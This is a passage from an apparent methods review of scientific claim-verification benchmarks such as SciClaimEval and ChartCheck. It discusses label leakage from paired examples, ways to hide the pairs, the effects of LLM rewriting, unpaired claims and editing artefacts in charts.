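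They also found that the order of the development file revealed the labels, since each supported example came just before its refuted partner. A model that saw both versions side by side chose the supporting one 97% of the time when it came first and 82% when it came second, so a preference for the first image was enough to raise the score. Their software once used the hidden pairing field by mistake and gave Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, an implausible score of 99.4%, which they corrected to 74.4%.

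The best system without the shortcut may be fairly close to human performance on this test, so the organisers may be too pessimistic in concluding that judging a single claim against its evidence remains an open problem. That system had a pair accuracy of 73.8% and labelled 86.5% of individual examples correctly. Graduate students and researchers who labelled 80 examples from the first release had average F1 scores of 87.9 on tables and 89.6 on figures. A person who is right 89% of the time and makes independent errors on the two versions would have a pair accuracy of about 79%. However, 80 examples are too few to be sure of the comparison.

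ChartCheck has a milder form of the same weakness. Because a typical chart has equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, a system could rank the claims about a chart and label the top half "supports". There is no sign in ChartCheck's published scores that anyone did this, but a benchmark's rules should forbid it.

### Hiding the pairs

The NTCIR task had no rule against comparing examples, though one would be easy to add. Honest teams would follow it, but the organisers would have to rely on the teams' own descriptions of their systems to check compliance. Shuffling and renumbering the examples removes the clue in the file order but leaves the matching text in place.

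Another option is to publish only one version of each pair in the test set, chosen at random. The wording still can't predict the label reliably, because chance decides which version of the evidence each claim gets. However, this halves the test set. SciClaimEval's 432 test pairs would become 432 examples, and a score of about 74% would have a margin of error of about four points instead of three. Pair accuracy would also be impossible to calculate. To keep both versions, the organisers can run the systems themselves, one example at a time and with no memory between examples. This is the most secure arrangement but also the most work, especially for systems that call a company's model over the internet.

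Having a language model reword the claim in one of the two examples would stop the texts from matching, but Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) give some reasons for caution in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* They had a language model rewrite SciClaimEval's claims in five ways, such as correcting the grammar or making the tone more cautious. In a separate test, they had it insert a single word. They then ran 11 open models on the original and rewritten claims with the same evidence, ten times each, and took the share of "supports" answers as each model's confidence in the claim.

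Accuracy mostly held steady, and in most settings fewer than 15% of verdicts changed. But the cautious rewrites raised confidence in refuted claims by 2 to 9 percentage points in all 11 models, and inserting one cautious word had a smaller effect in the same direction. In the worst case, cautious rewriting reduced one model's pair accuracy from 20.8% to 13.5%. Some of this is reasonable, because "approximately 46.6%" is harder to refute than "46.6%". The shifts remained when the researchers left out rewrites that put cautious words before numbers or comparisons, though such a filter can't catch every change in meaning. Four researchers checked 282 rewrites and judged that 81.8% kept the original meaning, but they often disagreed about which ones did not.

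Rewording one side of each pair would therefore make the supported and refuted versions differ in wording again, which is the problem the pairs solved. It probably wouldn't hide the pairs either, because a program could match the two paraphrases or the nearly identical charts.

### Unpaired claims and traces of editing

SciClaimEval's annotators found no edit that was both logical and challenging for 93 supported claims, so these claims have no refuted counterpart. A claim that appears only once in the dataset is always supported, and Bao and colleagues labelled all such claims as supported. These claims count towards ordinary accuracy but not pair accuracy.

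Wu and colleagues dropped the unpaired claims. This is simple, but it disproportionately removes figure claims, which made up 67 of the 88 unpaired claims in the first release. Builders who want to keep the unpaired claims could instead delete the supported claim from each of 93 randomly chosen pairs. Half of the unpaired claims would then be supported and half refuted, but the benchmark would lose 93 examples.

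Editing can also leave marks on the chart, such as a slightly different font or a blurred patch around a new label. A model could then learn that charts with such marks refute their claims. Ho and colleagues measured how similar the original and edited figures were and found that legend and category swaps changed the image least. In one pair that Bao and colleagues examined, a legend swap altered 0.3% of the pixels. These measures show how much of the picture changed, but even a small change can look odd.

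A chart-only baseline, a model trained to predict the label from the image without the claim, tests for these cues directly. In a fully paired dataset it should score about 50%. If it scores higher, the builders can redraw both versions of each chart with the same software, but this requires the underlying numbers, which don't come with ChartCheck's charts. An easier alternative is to edit the originals too, for example by replacing a legend label with the same text in the font used for the altered version.

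A system can judge a claim about a chart with a swapped legend without detecting the swap. If the legend now gives hydro the 10% slice, the claim that hydro is the primary source is false for that chart, and anyone who reads the legend can see it. Bao and colleagues argue that legend swaps are undetectable because the edited chart is consistent with itself, and they blame most of their remaining errors on this. Their objection holds only for a system that is trying to work out which chart is genuine, and such a system could also look up the source. The team built a checker that compared the image with the text of the paper. It caught a table cell reading 80.52% where the paper gave 85.52%, but it raised pair accuracy by only 0.1 points. A system with web access could find ChartCheck's originals on Wikimedia Commons, so a test with edited charts should run offline.

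Some of the team's other complaints were justified. One edit made a result more statistically significant without changing its direction, so the claim was still true and the "refuted" label was wrong. The organisers agreed to remove the three clearest cases the team reported. An edited chart therefore needs the same independent check as a new claim.
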